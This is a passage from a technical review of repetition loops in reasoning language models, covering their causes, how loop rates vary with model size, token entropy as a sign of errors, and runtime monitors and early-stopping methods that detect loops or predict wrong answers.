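Duan and colleagues explain a statement loop in two stages. It begins with an impasse, in which the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. The text fills with words that introduce another attempt, such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The researchers compared 50 looping answers with 50 normal ones and found that, just before a loop, these words were more frequent than usual and the model directed an unusually large share of its attention to earlier uses of them.

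The loop then persists because of how the model distributes its attention. Reasoning models attend mainly to the first few tokens, which attract attention whatever they contain, and to the most recent ones. Duan and colleagues call this "V-shaped" attention because it is high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. It causes no trouble while the recent text is varied, but once that text is repetitive, the model bases its next prediction mostly on the repetitions, which makes another one more likely. The earlier reasoning, which might suggest a way out of the loop, has less and less influence.

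Numerical loops can start even when the model is not stuck. A task such as writing out a long decimal expansion fills the recent text with similar digits, and the same pattern of attention then produces the loop.

The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. The researchers observed attention during loops but did not change it to see whether the loops stopped, so the repetition could partly have caused the shift in attention. The account also covers loops with quite different origins. The same pattern could appear when a model lacks an idea, fails to settle on a correct answer or copies out digits.

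### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping. Considering numerical and statement loops separately resolves part of the disagreement. The table gives LoopBench rates at temperature 0.6 for two model families, R1-Distill-Qwen, starting at 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3, starting at 8 billion.

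| Family and kind of loop | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, statement loops | 44.9% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, statement loops | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, numerical loops | 17.1% | 19.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3, numerical loops | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.4% |

Statement loops became rarer with size in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would expect. Numerical loops became more common with size in Qwen3 and showed no clear trend in R1-Distill-Qwen. The two trends in Qwen3 nearly cancel, so its combined loop rate stays close to 30% across sizes.

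Duan and colleagues also compared models across families, where differences in training can matter more than size. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model had more than three times as many statement loops as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tested no reasoning model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so their results don't cover the range where Pipis and colleagues found the largest drop.

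Decoding settings and detection rules affect the rates a good deal, but they explain less of the disagreement. When Pipis and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding and no repetition penalty, it looped on 49% of AIME answers. In LoopBench's most cautious setting, with a temperature of 0.1 and the repetition penalty, it looped on 17% of the 2025 problems. Pipis and colleagues also tried a looser detection rule, which required a sequence of only 10 tokens to appear 10 times. This raised QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%, mostly by flagging harmless repetition of mathematical expressions, but the smaller models in each family still had higher rates.

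Larger reasoning models from the same family usually seem to produce fewer statement loops, at least when their training is similar. This pattern does not extend to numerical loops or to every kind of task. In the tests by Lazaridis and colleagues, for instance, only the two larger Gemma 4 models looped on the episodes of *The Wire*.

The most recent figures show that training can remove the link between model size and looping. In *Jais 3*, published in November 2026, the smallest model looped most after supervised fine-tuning and the largest looped least. The Jais Team then applied Antidoom and a final stage of reinforcement learning, after which the models looped in only 0.2% to 1.1% of outputs. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, though it is very unlikely to be the most knowledgeable of the six.

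The reinforcement learning may have helped because it penalised loops. Mathematics answers that ran out of space received no reward, and repetition reduced the reward in instruction-following tasks. The tests used temperatures of 0.1 to 0.6, lower than the Jais Team recommends, so loops should be even rarer in normal use. When developers train against loops this effectively, a low loop rate is weak evidence of what a model can do.

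### How many failures contain a loop

Most of these studies measure how often models loop, but not what share of their failures contain a loop. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that share for three R1-Distill-Qwen models on AIME 2025. It counts an answer as looping if the model keeps returning to a line of reasoning it has already rejected, so the count includes semantic loops.

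| Model size | Failed answers with a loop, greedy decoding | Failed answers with a loop, top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| 7B | 52% | 38% |
| 14B | 44% | 28% |

A perfect loop detector would have caught most of the smallest model's failures under greedy decoding, but it would have missed 72% of the largest model's failures with sampling, which is closer to normal use. Loops became a weaker warning sign of failure as the models improved, much as repetition did in the factual lists that Ivgi and colleagues studied.

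*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers 960 answers to AIME 2025 problems from each of three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original, one trained with an existing method called RaR, and one trained with the paper's own method, SRaR. An answer counts as looping if it has more than 20 self-correcting phrases, restarts its numbered steps, repeats a step heading, or has more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. The reported loop rates and accuracies imply the following detection and false positive rates.

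| Version of Qwen3-8B | Wrong answers with a loop | Correct answers with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 68% |
| Trained with RaR | 60% | 30% |
| Trained with SRaR | 31% | 22% |

In the original model, correct answers contained loops more often than wrong ones. After training with SRaR, using loops to identify wrong answers would have flagged fewer than a third of them, along with more than a fifth of the correct answers. This definition of a loop is much looser than the one Pipis and colleagues used, and it probably includes a lot of useful checking. A stricter definition would flag less of that checking, but also fewer wrong answers.

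In one case, length alone was a far better signal. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems, the small reasoning model Nemotron-4B got 88% of its answers right when they were shorter than 2,000 tokens, but only 0.6% when they were between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. The long answers did not necessarily contain repeated text.

A loop is also a stronger sign of failure in hard tasks than in easy ones. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models navigate from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, and a loop is a return to a page they have already visited. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks but recovered in 62% of those cases. On the hard tasks, most models almost never recovered, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, at 12%.

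## Token entropy: why errors and loops point in opposite directions

A monitor that can read a model's token probabilities might detect problems before they are visible in the text. The obvious quantity to watch is token entropy, which tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones but is close to zero in an established loop. A monitor that treats low entropy as confidence will therefore rate a loop among the model's most confident outputs.

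Some methods already treat low entropy as a sign of confidence. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) stops a model's reasoning early when its entropy falls below a threshold, which reduces computation by 25% to 50% without lowering accuracy. Such a rule could end a loop early, but it would also treat the looping model as confident in its answer.

### Wrong answers have higher entropy on average

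In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 500 competition problems 20 times each. Average token entropy was 0.371 nats in wrong answers and 0.177 nats in correct ones (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 of the problems, and on 88% of these the wrong answers had higher entropy. The difference therefore can't be due only to hard problems producing both more errors and more uncertainty.

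The researchers also calculated the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Jasiński and colleagues used for Whisper. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and two right answers have entropies of 0.2 and 0.05. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

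Average entropy had an AUROC of 0.746, which is well above chance but too low to flag wrong answers reliably. If the entropies of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the right answers would flag only about 36% of the wrong ones.

The signal was also weaker on problems the model rarely or never solved. Its wrong answers to these tended to have lower entropy, while its occasional wrong answers to problems it usually solved had high entropy. High entropy may therefore be a better sign of a slip than of missing ability.

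Ding and colleagues used this to repair answers. Their method finds the most uncertain token, goes back to a nearby jump in entropy, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It solved 77.6% of the problems, compared with 73.2% when the same number of rewrites all started at random points. The researchers found no clear rise in entropy in about a third of the remaining failures. These confident errors made up 7.6% of all problems.

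Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine an answer's average entropy with its highest value. They first collect token entropies from answers that a judge has marked as sound. F(x) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of x or less. Their Calibrated Entropy Score is

CES = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

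and a high score suggests a hallucination. For example, if the average is above 80% of the reference tokens and the highest value is above 99%, the score is about 0.89.

Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across the question sets. Average entropy alone came within about 0.02 of these results. They built the reference from the same answers they tested, so the results may be slightly optimistic. They acknowledge that the score can't detect a false answer that the model gives with high probability.

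*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in entropy instead of its level. On AIME 2024 problems, entropy fell more often and more sharply during correct reasoning than during incorrect reasoning, where the model's predictions tended to stay uncertain. The paper interprets a fall as the point where the model commits to a step. But entropy also falls at the start of a loop, so a sudden drop can be a sign of either correct reasoning or a loop.

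### Errors by models that give the right answer some probability

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) examined the first token of answers to short factual questions and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer. In one case the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which the model could have started with "Saint", "St" or "C". Together, the correct openings had a probability of about 0.5, but none was above 0.25. Greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because its probability was higher, at 0.31.

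Entropy treats these spellings as different answers. A model that is certain of the answer but splits its probability evenly among three ways of writing it has an entropy of 1.58 bits, the same as a model that splits its probability evenly among three different people.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if the model gave correct openings at least 0.2 of the probability. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the share of wrong answers that were commitment failures rose with model size within each family, from 16% in the smallest models to 47% in Llama 3.1 70B.

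These figures probably overstate how often the models knew the answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token matched a correct answer and the model went wrong later, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have reflected "Adam Levine" rather than the correct answer. In the clearer cases, the first token was wrong even though correct openings had a probability of at least 0.2. These cases made up only 3% to 10% of wrong answers.

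In those clearer cases, larger instruction-tuned models also gave the wrong token a higher probability. The average rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of all sizes. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make some errors look more like knowledge.

Yeom and colleagues also collected 500 full-sentence answers from a 9-billion-parameter model. Entropy peaked where the model began to state its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers had somewhat higher entropy on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

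### How entropy changes as a loop sets in

Duan and colleagues found that the model's internal activity also changed when entropy fell at the start of a loop. They compared the activity vectors at the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, from one cycle to the next. In later cycles, the vectors' cosine similarity was almost 1, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same direction, and the distance between them was close to zero. The model was therefore in almost the same internal state each time it reached that point in the loop.

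The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell looping from normal internal activity in two reasoning models, and all of them were more than 99% accurate. Internal activity is therefore a reliable sign that a loop is under way, but the classifiers learned to recognise repetition rather than missing knowledge.

Entropy probably rises before it falls. Words such as "Wait" and "But" are most frequent just before a statement loop begins, and they usually appear where a model has several plausible ways to continue. This evidence is indirect because Duan and colleagues counted words from a list of typically high-entropy tokens.

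How suddenly entropy falls is less clear. Duan and colleagues describe an abrupt change, while Pipis and colleagues found a more gradual one. They plotted the probability of the most likely token in two looping answers to AIME problems, and it climbed towards 1 as each loop continued. They also drew a running average over 200 tokens, which would make even a sudden jump look gradual.

The experiments with pasted sentences in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* suggest that both descriptions can be right. After a single repetition, the typical token had a probability above 0.95. But it took between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model, before half of the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9 on every token. Average entropy can therefore fall quickly while a few tokens stay uncertain for many repetitions, and the model is most likely to leave the loop at those tokens.

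After 200 repetitions, the typical token's probability was at least 0.9975 in all eleven models. If one other token has all the remaining probability, the entropy is about 0.025 bits.

Together, these findings suggest the following sequence for a statement loop.

| Stage | What the model writes | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | New steps | Rises and falls constantly |
| Impasse | The same ideas in new words, with many uses of "Wait" and "But" | Probably high at those words |
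| First repetitions | Sentences it has already written | Falls quickly at most tokens, slowly at a few |
| Established loop | The same text over and over | Near zero |

The same failure can therefore have high, falling or near-zero entropy, depending on when a monitor measures it. Numerical loops may have no uncertain stage, since long calculations can cause them without the model reaching an impasse.

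### Identical loops with different entropy

Some loops begin without a fall in entropy. In the matched pairs that Mahaut and Franzon compared, the natural loops, which followed an ordinary sentence, had low entropy from the first cycle. The induced loops, which followed pasted copies of the same text, reached low entropy only after the second copy. A monitor that detects loops by a sudden drop in entropy could therefore miss natural loops, which matter most in normal use.

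The way the researchers built the prompts may explain part of this difference. A natural prompt includes everything the model wrote before the loop, and greedy decoding produces only text to which the model assigns high probability. An induced prompt lacks that earlier text, so the model has little basis for predicting the first copy.

The two kinds of loop also relied on different attention heads. Many heads contributed a little to natural loops, and none pushed strongly against them. In induced loops, a few heads pushed strongly towards the token that continued the loop while others pushed towards a different one, and this opposition grew with each cycle. One head that contributed strongly to natural loops pushed against induced ones.

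Natural and induced loops also responded differently to sampling. In one example, both prompts led the model to repeat the title of a *Mortal Kombat* film download under greedy decoding. With top-p sampling at 0.2, the natural prompt made the model repeat a different film title, and at 1.0 it didn't repeat anything. The induced prompt produced the original loop at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. In general, once a prompt contained several copies, induced loops tended to keep the same wording even at high top-p values, while natural loops varied more. Low confidence at the start of a loop therefore doesn't mean the loop will be easy to escape.

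### When training rewards low entropy

Training experiments give direct evidence that a model can achieve low entropy by repeating itself. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by rewarding low token entropy but not correct answers. The model already repeated itself fairly often, and training made this worse. After a few updates, it wrote the same character whatever the prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model improved at first, but then became less accurate and gave longer answers.

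*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar failure in programming. In a run with 16 sampled answers per problem, accuracy peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.9%. Meanwhile, the answers grew to their maximum length of about 8,100 tokens and entropy approached zero.

Jiang and colleagues rewarded falls in entropy instead. Their score for a piece of reasoning is

Σ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0) / ln(T + 1)

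where Hₜ is the entropy at token t and T is the number of tokens. Suppose five tokens have entropies of 0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The two falls are worth 1.39 and 0.79, for a score of 1.22. If the model then loops for 995 tokens with entropy constantly near zero, it gains almost nothing for further falls, and the greater length reduces the score to about 0.32.

This score gives little reward for staying in a loop, but it still counts the fall in entropy when one starts. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the bonus only when the final answer is correct. They caution that a fall in entropy doesn't show that a reasoning step is right. A monitor can't use this safeguard, because it has no correct answer to check against.

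### Why a single threshold fails

A monitor that flags only high entropy becomes less likely to flag an answer the longer the answer loops. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.371 nats, the figure for wrong answers in Ding and colleagues' test, and then enters a loop with an entropy of 0.01. After about 2,300 looped tokens, the average for the whole output falls below 0.177, the figure for correct answers. After 6,000 looped tokens, the average is 0.10.

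The Calibrated Entropy Score has the same weakness. A loop leaves the highest entropy unchanged and lowers the average, so the score tends to fall with each repetition. Villani and colleagues prove that their test becomes more reliable as answers get longer. The proof assumes that hallucinations have higher average entropy and that each token's entropy is independent of the others, but a loop violates both assumptions.

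Adding a lower threshold would catch established loops, but it would also flag normal text. Yeom and colleagues found that entropy is near zero at most tokens even in ordinary answers, because grammar and spelling often leave only one sensible continuation. In their largest instruction-tuned models, entropy at the second token of an answer was about 0.05 when the first two tokens matched a correct answer. Requiring near-zero entropy over a long stretch would avoid flagging most ordinary sentences, but a monitor could still flag a model that was correctly copying a document or writing out a repeating decimal.

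Low entropy shows only that the model strongly prefers one next token. The model may know the answer, be confidently wrong or be copying its own text. In a loop, most of the evidence about what the model knew comes from the tokens before the repetition took hold, when the probabilities still depended mainly on the task. High entropy in those earlier tokens is consistent with missing knowledge, but it could also mean that the model had several good ways to continue.

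## Monitors that watch for loops while a model reasons

A runtime monitor can check a model's text, its token probabilities or its internal activity, or use a second model to judge the text. Text checks take the least computation, and they work with any model whose reasoning is visible. Internal activity is normally available only to whoever runs the model. A second model doesn't need that access, but it takes the most computation because it has to process all the text again.

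Monitors also differ in what they try to detect. Some look for a loop that has already begun, while others try to predict a loop, find text that adds nothing, or predict a wrong answer. Only predicting a wrong answer directly concerns what the model can do. The other monitors can also raise an alarm when the model knows the answer.

### Checking the text and token probabilities

The simplest rule counts exact repeats. When Duan and colleagues tested a way to end loops, they intervened after a digit pattern repeated 20 times or a sentence repeated three times. Such a rule can detect a loop only after it has started, and it would miss a semantic loop.

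Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, combine text and token probabilities. Their monitor looks for three signs of a loop, the first two in the last 256 tokens:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its original size.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for about six tokens in a row.

At least two of these must hold, and the text must also have almost stopped introducing anything new or have an ending that repeats in a short cycle. The monitor skips the first 64 tokens of an output and waits 32 tokens after each intervention.

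These limits are strict. A text that compresses to 12% of its size has a compression ratio of about 8.3, while Whisper retries at a ratio of 2.4. Strict limits should prevent many false alarms, but they also miss some loops. If a model keeps repeating a paragraph with 100 different tokens, at least 39% of the tokens in a full window are distinct, well above the limit. The compression check would probably miss this loop too. Reasoning models often repeat whole paragraphs, as Qwen3-32B did with its puzzle about liars.

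Token probabilities alone were a poor trigger. On prompts designed to cause loops, a version of LoopGuard that used only the run of high probabilities left 35.4% of outputs looping, and 21.2% of its interventions came early in the text. With all its checks, LoopGuard left 1.3% of outputs looping, and 1.7% of its interventions came early. Ordinary text also contains many near-certain tokens, so a monitor needs other signs as well to identify a loop.

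### A warning before the loop starts

The classifiers that Duan and colleagues trained on internal activity were more than 98% accurate at recognising a statement loop under way. Predicting a loop is harder, because the model is still writing new sentences. Their early warning covers only statement loops and works as follows:

1. After each sentence, average the activity of the model's last layer over the sentence's tokens. This gives a vector, h.
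2. Calculate a score, x = w·h + b, where w and b come from a linear classifier. A positive score means that the activity resembles a loop.
3. Update a running total, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r), where r is the average score in outputs that don't loop.
4. Raise an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. The number was three to five, depending on the model.

Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. One unusual sentence has little effect on the total, but a series of slightly raised scores adds up. The total can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of normal reasoning doesn't delay a later alarm.

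Suppose r is −1, the threshold is 5, and the total must exceed it for three sentences in a row.

| Sentence | Score | Score minus r | Running total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | Alarm |

Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight reasoning models with greedy decoding. For each model, the test set contained at least 50 outputs with loops and 50 without. The monitor raised an alarm before the loop in 64% to 76% of the looping outputs, and raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of the outputs without loops. On average, a successful warning came about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition started, early enough to save a good deal of computation.

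Requiring several sentences in a row above the threshold made a large difference. When a single sentence was enough, the detection rate rose to 72–86%, but the false positive rate rose to 40–62%.

Those false positive rates are surprisingly high given how the researchers set the threshold. They multiplied the highest total seen in normal outputs by 1.2 to 1.5. If they used 50 normal outputs, a new output of the same kind would exceed even the original maximum only about once in 51 cases. The test outputs may have differed from those outputs in some way, such as length, since a running total has more chances to rise in a longer text. Anyone using the method would need to set the threshold on outputs like those they expect in practice.

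The detection rate may also be somewhat inflated, because an alarm counts as a success no matter how long before the loop it comes. The monitor flags at least 24% of outputs that never loop, so some of its successes may be false alarms that happened to precede a loop.

### How rare loops affect the alarms

Half the outputs in a balanced test set contain loops, but the share is usually much smaller in normal use. A larger share of the monitor's alarms will then be false, even if its detection and false positive rates stay the same.

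Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 74% and a false positive rate of 24%, the figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. If 3% of 10,000 outputs loop, it catches 222 of the 300 loops but also flags 2,328 of the 9,700 outputs that don't loop. Only 222 of its 2,550 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other loop rates.

| Outputs that loop | Correct alarms per 10,000 outputs | False alarms per 10,000 outputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
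|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,700 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 3% | 222 | 2,328 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 37 | 2,388 | 1.5% |

These figures are illustrative, because the monitor's rates come from tasks designed to provoke loops and may differ on ordinary questions. If 3% of outputs loop and the monitor detects 74% of them, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 2.3% for half the alarms to be correct.

Duan and colleagues classified outputs by whether they looped, not by whether their answers were right. A correct alarm therefore means only that a loop followed, and the "false" alarms may include outputs with wrong answers. The test doesn't measure how well the warning identifies missing knowledge.

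### Detecting reasoning that adds nothing

Some monitors look for a broader kind of waste. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Word Salad Chopper* that reasoning models spend much of their output on useless repetition. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) developed a method that takes little compute to detect such repetition during generation.

Their method uses a small module that many recent models already have for generating text faster. The module drafts the next few tokens, and the main model then checks them together. The researchers add one or more trained vectors at the end of the text, run the module on them and pass its output to a linear classifier. This adds little computation because the module has already processed the earlier text. For Qwen3.5-9B with one added vector, the method trains only about 8,200 weights.

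The training and test data came from about 10,000 reasoning traces that Qwen3.5-Plus wrote for mathematics, physics and other questions. GPT-5.4 labelled a trace as repetitive if the model reached an answer and then kept revisiting it without adding anything new. On a balanced test set of 200 traces, the method was 85.0% to 91.5% accurate, depending on the model and the number of added vectors. Two other kinds of probe on internal activity scored between 82.5% and 89.5%. A difference of two percentage points is four traces, so the test can't reliably rank the best probes.

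One of the paper's examples shows why this label is poor evidence of missing knowledge. The model is asked for the average collection period of a company with $198,000 in credit sales, whose customers owe it $14,000 at the start of the year and $22,000 at the end. The model divides the sales by the average amount owed, $18,000, to get 11, then divides 365 days by 11 to get 33.2 days. This is correct, but the model keeps checking it, so the trace counts as repetitive. A monitor that flags this trace has detected wasted text from a model that could solve the problem.

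The data may also contain few endless loops, because the researchers removed traces longer than 8,192 tokens. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote all the traces, but the probes used the internal activity of other models processing that text. The test doesn't show how well a probe would track a model as it starts to loop in its own output.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov also asked a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge the traces. It was 51.5% accurate, about as good as guessing. The low accuracy may be due more to the instructions than to the model. GPT-5.4 had to flag only obvious cases of returning to an answer already reached, while GPT-5.4-mini had to flag any trace that was "noticeably repetitive". Many traces with sound reasoning restate something, so the two models may have been applying different definitions. The result isn't enough to rule out judge models, but it shows the importance of defining repetition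 precisely.

Even a good probe would raise many false alarms where repetition is rare. If 3% of traces were repetitive, and a probe correctly classified 90% of those and 90% of the rest, about 22% of its alarms would be correct. The paper does not give separate detection and false positive rates.

### Predicting failure before reasoning begins

A monitor can also predict whether a model's answer will be wrong without looking for loops. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group) apply a linear classifier to the model's internal state at the last token of the question to predict whether its final answer will be correct. The model has not written anything at that point, so no loop can have formed.

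Classifiers used the internal states of four reasoning models to predict whether each model would solve questions from a mixture of mathematics competitions. On a set with equal numbers of solved and unsolved questions, they were 96.7% to 98.9% accurate. Part of this accuracy could come from recognising which competition a question belongs to, or from surface features such as its length. But classifiers that used only the source of the question were 63% to 67% accurate, and those that used only surface features were 56% to 72% accurate, so the internal state contained additional information about whether the model would succeed.

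Accuracy was lower when all the questions came from a single, easier source. It ranged from 70% to 89% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. On programming problems, it ranged from 77% to 94%, perhaps because a program's difficulty is harder to judge before starting to write it. Zhang and colleagues caution that the signal may partly reflect how hard a question is in general, not the limits of a particular model.

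They also trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and tested them on easier mathematics. The classifiers caught 90.5% to 100% of the failures. But the models fail most questions in that exam, so a classifier trained on it might predict failure too readily. The researchers give no false positive rate for this test, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

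Their other monitor needs only the text. It counts confident phrases, such as "no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm stuck". It predicts failure if uncertain phrases are more frequent than confident ones through enough of the reasoning. In a comparison of phrase lists, the full list separated solved from unsolved mathematics questions with 82% to 89% accuracy.

The list of uncertain phrases includes "wait" and "hmm". Duan and colleagues found that similar words become more frequent just before a statement loop, but here they help predict wrong answers whether or not a loop follows. For programming problems, the first 2% of the reasoning was enough to separate solved from unsolved problems with at least 97% accuracy. A live monitor would have trouble using that exact cut-off, because the total length of the reasoning isn't known until it ends.

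In the same experiments, models also failed without looping endlessly. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off almost every wrong answer, but when Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to each model's maximum, between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, all of these outputs finished. On average, they took only about 5,000 to 6,000 tokens to reach a wrong answer. Some may have contained a shorter loop, but a monitor that looked for loops running to the maximum length would have caught none of these failures.

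### How much computation early stopping saves

When their monitors predict failure, Zhang and colleagues have the model write a short outline of an approach instead of a full solution. They report that this reduces token use by 62.7% to 93.6%, but those figures cover only questions the model would have got wrong. The table gives the results of the more economical monitor for each model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

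| Model | Basis of the prediction | Tokens saved on failed questions | Tokens saved on all questions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | Phrases | 62.7% | 20.8% | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | Internal state | 69.7% | 16.4% | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Internal state | 86.2% | 42.4% | −0.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Internal state | 93.6% | 27.9% | 0.0 |

The savings over all questions are still substantial, and these monitors cut off no more than 4% of the answers that would have been correct. They might do worse outside competition mathematics, where the classifiers were less accurate.

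An audit from November 2026 gives reason to check such claims on other tasks. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on five models and eight benchmarks. It did not test the monitors described above, but both kinds of method have to judge an answer before the model has finished working on it. The methods in the audit try to stop once the model has reasoned enough to answer, while Zhang and colleagues try to avoid reasoning that will fail.

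The audit replayed the same recorded reasoning for every method and counted the tokens each method used to decide when to stop. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and science questions for two of the models.

| Method | Basis for stopping | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | None | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| No reasoning | None | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty | 82.4% | 80.2% |
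| EntroCut | Entropy | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| DEER | Short trial continuations | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| PUMA | Trial answers and earlier reasoning | 79.9% | 65.1% |
| Thought Calibration | Internal state | 66.1% | 30.8% |
| TERMINATOR | Internal state | 45.0% | 57.2% |

Statistical Early Exit preserved accuracy but was only slightly more efficient than full reasoning. The other methods in the table all lost accuracy. Thought Calibration made Qwen3.5-4B less accurate than it was with no reasoning. Both methods based on internal state were trained on mathematics problems, and Nguyen and colleagues note that such methods depend on how well the signal carries over to new models and tasks. The monitor in *Stop Before You Fail* also depends on this.

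EntroCut's results also cast doubt on whether a model can safely stop reasoning when entropy falls. Sharma and Chopra reported that their entropy rule saved computation without lowering accuracy, but a related rule lowered accuracy by 5 and 10 percentage points in these two models.

In the audit, a judge model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, also scored how well the reasoning supported the final answer. Among the full-length outputs that scored below 50 out of 100, the main fault was circular repetition in only 2.9%. The reasoning contradicted the final answer in 49.0% and left out necessary steps in 36.1%. A perfect repetition monitor would therefore have missed most of the badly justified outputs. These percentages are not detection rates for missing knowledge, because the judge's labels are automatic and cover both correct and wrong answers.

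### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to a detected loop is to end the output. This saves computation, but a false alarm cuts off an answer that might have been sound. A gentler option is to tell the model to finish. Duan and colleagues inserted "Conclude now and provide the answer." into looping text. For statement loops, between 58% and 82% of the outputs then ended their reasoning within about 4,000 tokens, depending on the model.

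Acting on the early warning instead raised the success rate to between 66% and 88%, an improvement of only one to four outputs out of 50 for each model. Duan and colleagues counted an output as a success if the model ended its reasoning, whether or not the answer was right.

A model that is forced to stop reasoning may continue reasoning in its final answer. Nguyen and colleagues searched answers given after a forced stop for words such as "wait" and other signs of continued reasoning. When the stop came early, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained these signs, while GPT-oss-20B's almost never did. A monitor that covers only the reasoning could therefore miss a loop that resumes in the answer.

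Abstaining is safer if the model probably can't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare their short outlines with the original long responses on a five-point scale for avoiding misleading content. The outlines scored 3.6 to 4.8, and the originals scored 2.2 to 2.6. An outline makes the failure clear to the user, though it doesn't solve the problem.

LoopGuard tries to get the model out of a loop by changing which earlier text it can attend to. As a model writes, it caches its attention calculations for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them. After an alarm, LoopGuard removes the repeated ending from this cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which usually contain instructions, along with a sparse selection of older text and some recent text from outside the loop. If another alarm soon follows, it keeps less of the recent text.

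Xu and colleagues tested this repair on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with greedy decoding. One task was to extract names and other details from news articles in a strict format. In the other, the model had to draft, correct and expand a text and then repeat the process, so the instructions themselves called for some repetition. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of outputs looped until they reached the 2,500-token limit, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard.

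The study defines a loop using the same limits on distinct tokens and compression that trigger LoopGuard, so LoopGuard's repairs directly change the quantities used to score it. One intervention was also rarely enough. In one test, LoopGuard intervened an average of 4.8 times per output, which suggests that the models often started repeating themselves again.

Xu and colleagues did not report whether the repaired outputs were correct, although an extraction task would have allowed them to check. With LoopGuard, the score on a separate set of questions that require facts from several articles rose slightly, from 50.5 to 53.6 out of 100. LoopGuard did no visible harm there, but they did not say how often it intervened.

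Another option is resampling, which works well when the model could have done the task, as with most of the captions that Warner Bros. Discovery's system retried. When the model lacks the knowledge, resampling can replace a visible loop with a fluent but wrong answer. In the lists that Ivgi and colleagues studied, a higher temperature similarly replaced repetitions with false answers.

Suppose a model can't answer a question, and each attempt has a 60% chance of looping and a 40% chance of giving a plausible wrong answer. If the system retries after every loop, up to three attempts in all, the chance of ending in a loop falls to 22%, but the chance that the user sees a wrong answer rises from 40% to 78%. A system that resamples should therefore record the alarm and check the new answer in some other way, for example by running the code or comparing the answer with a source.

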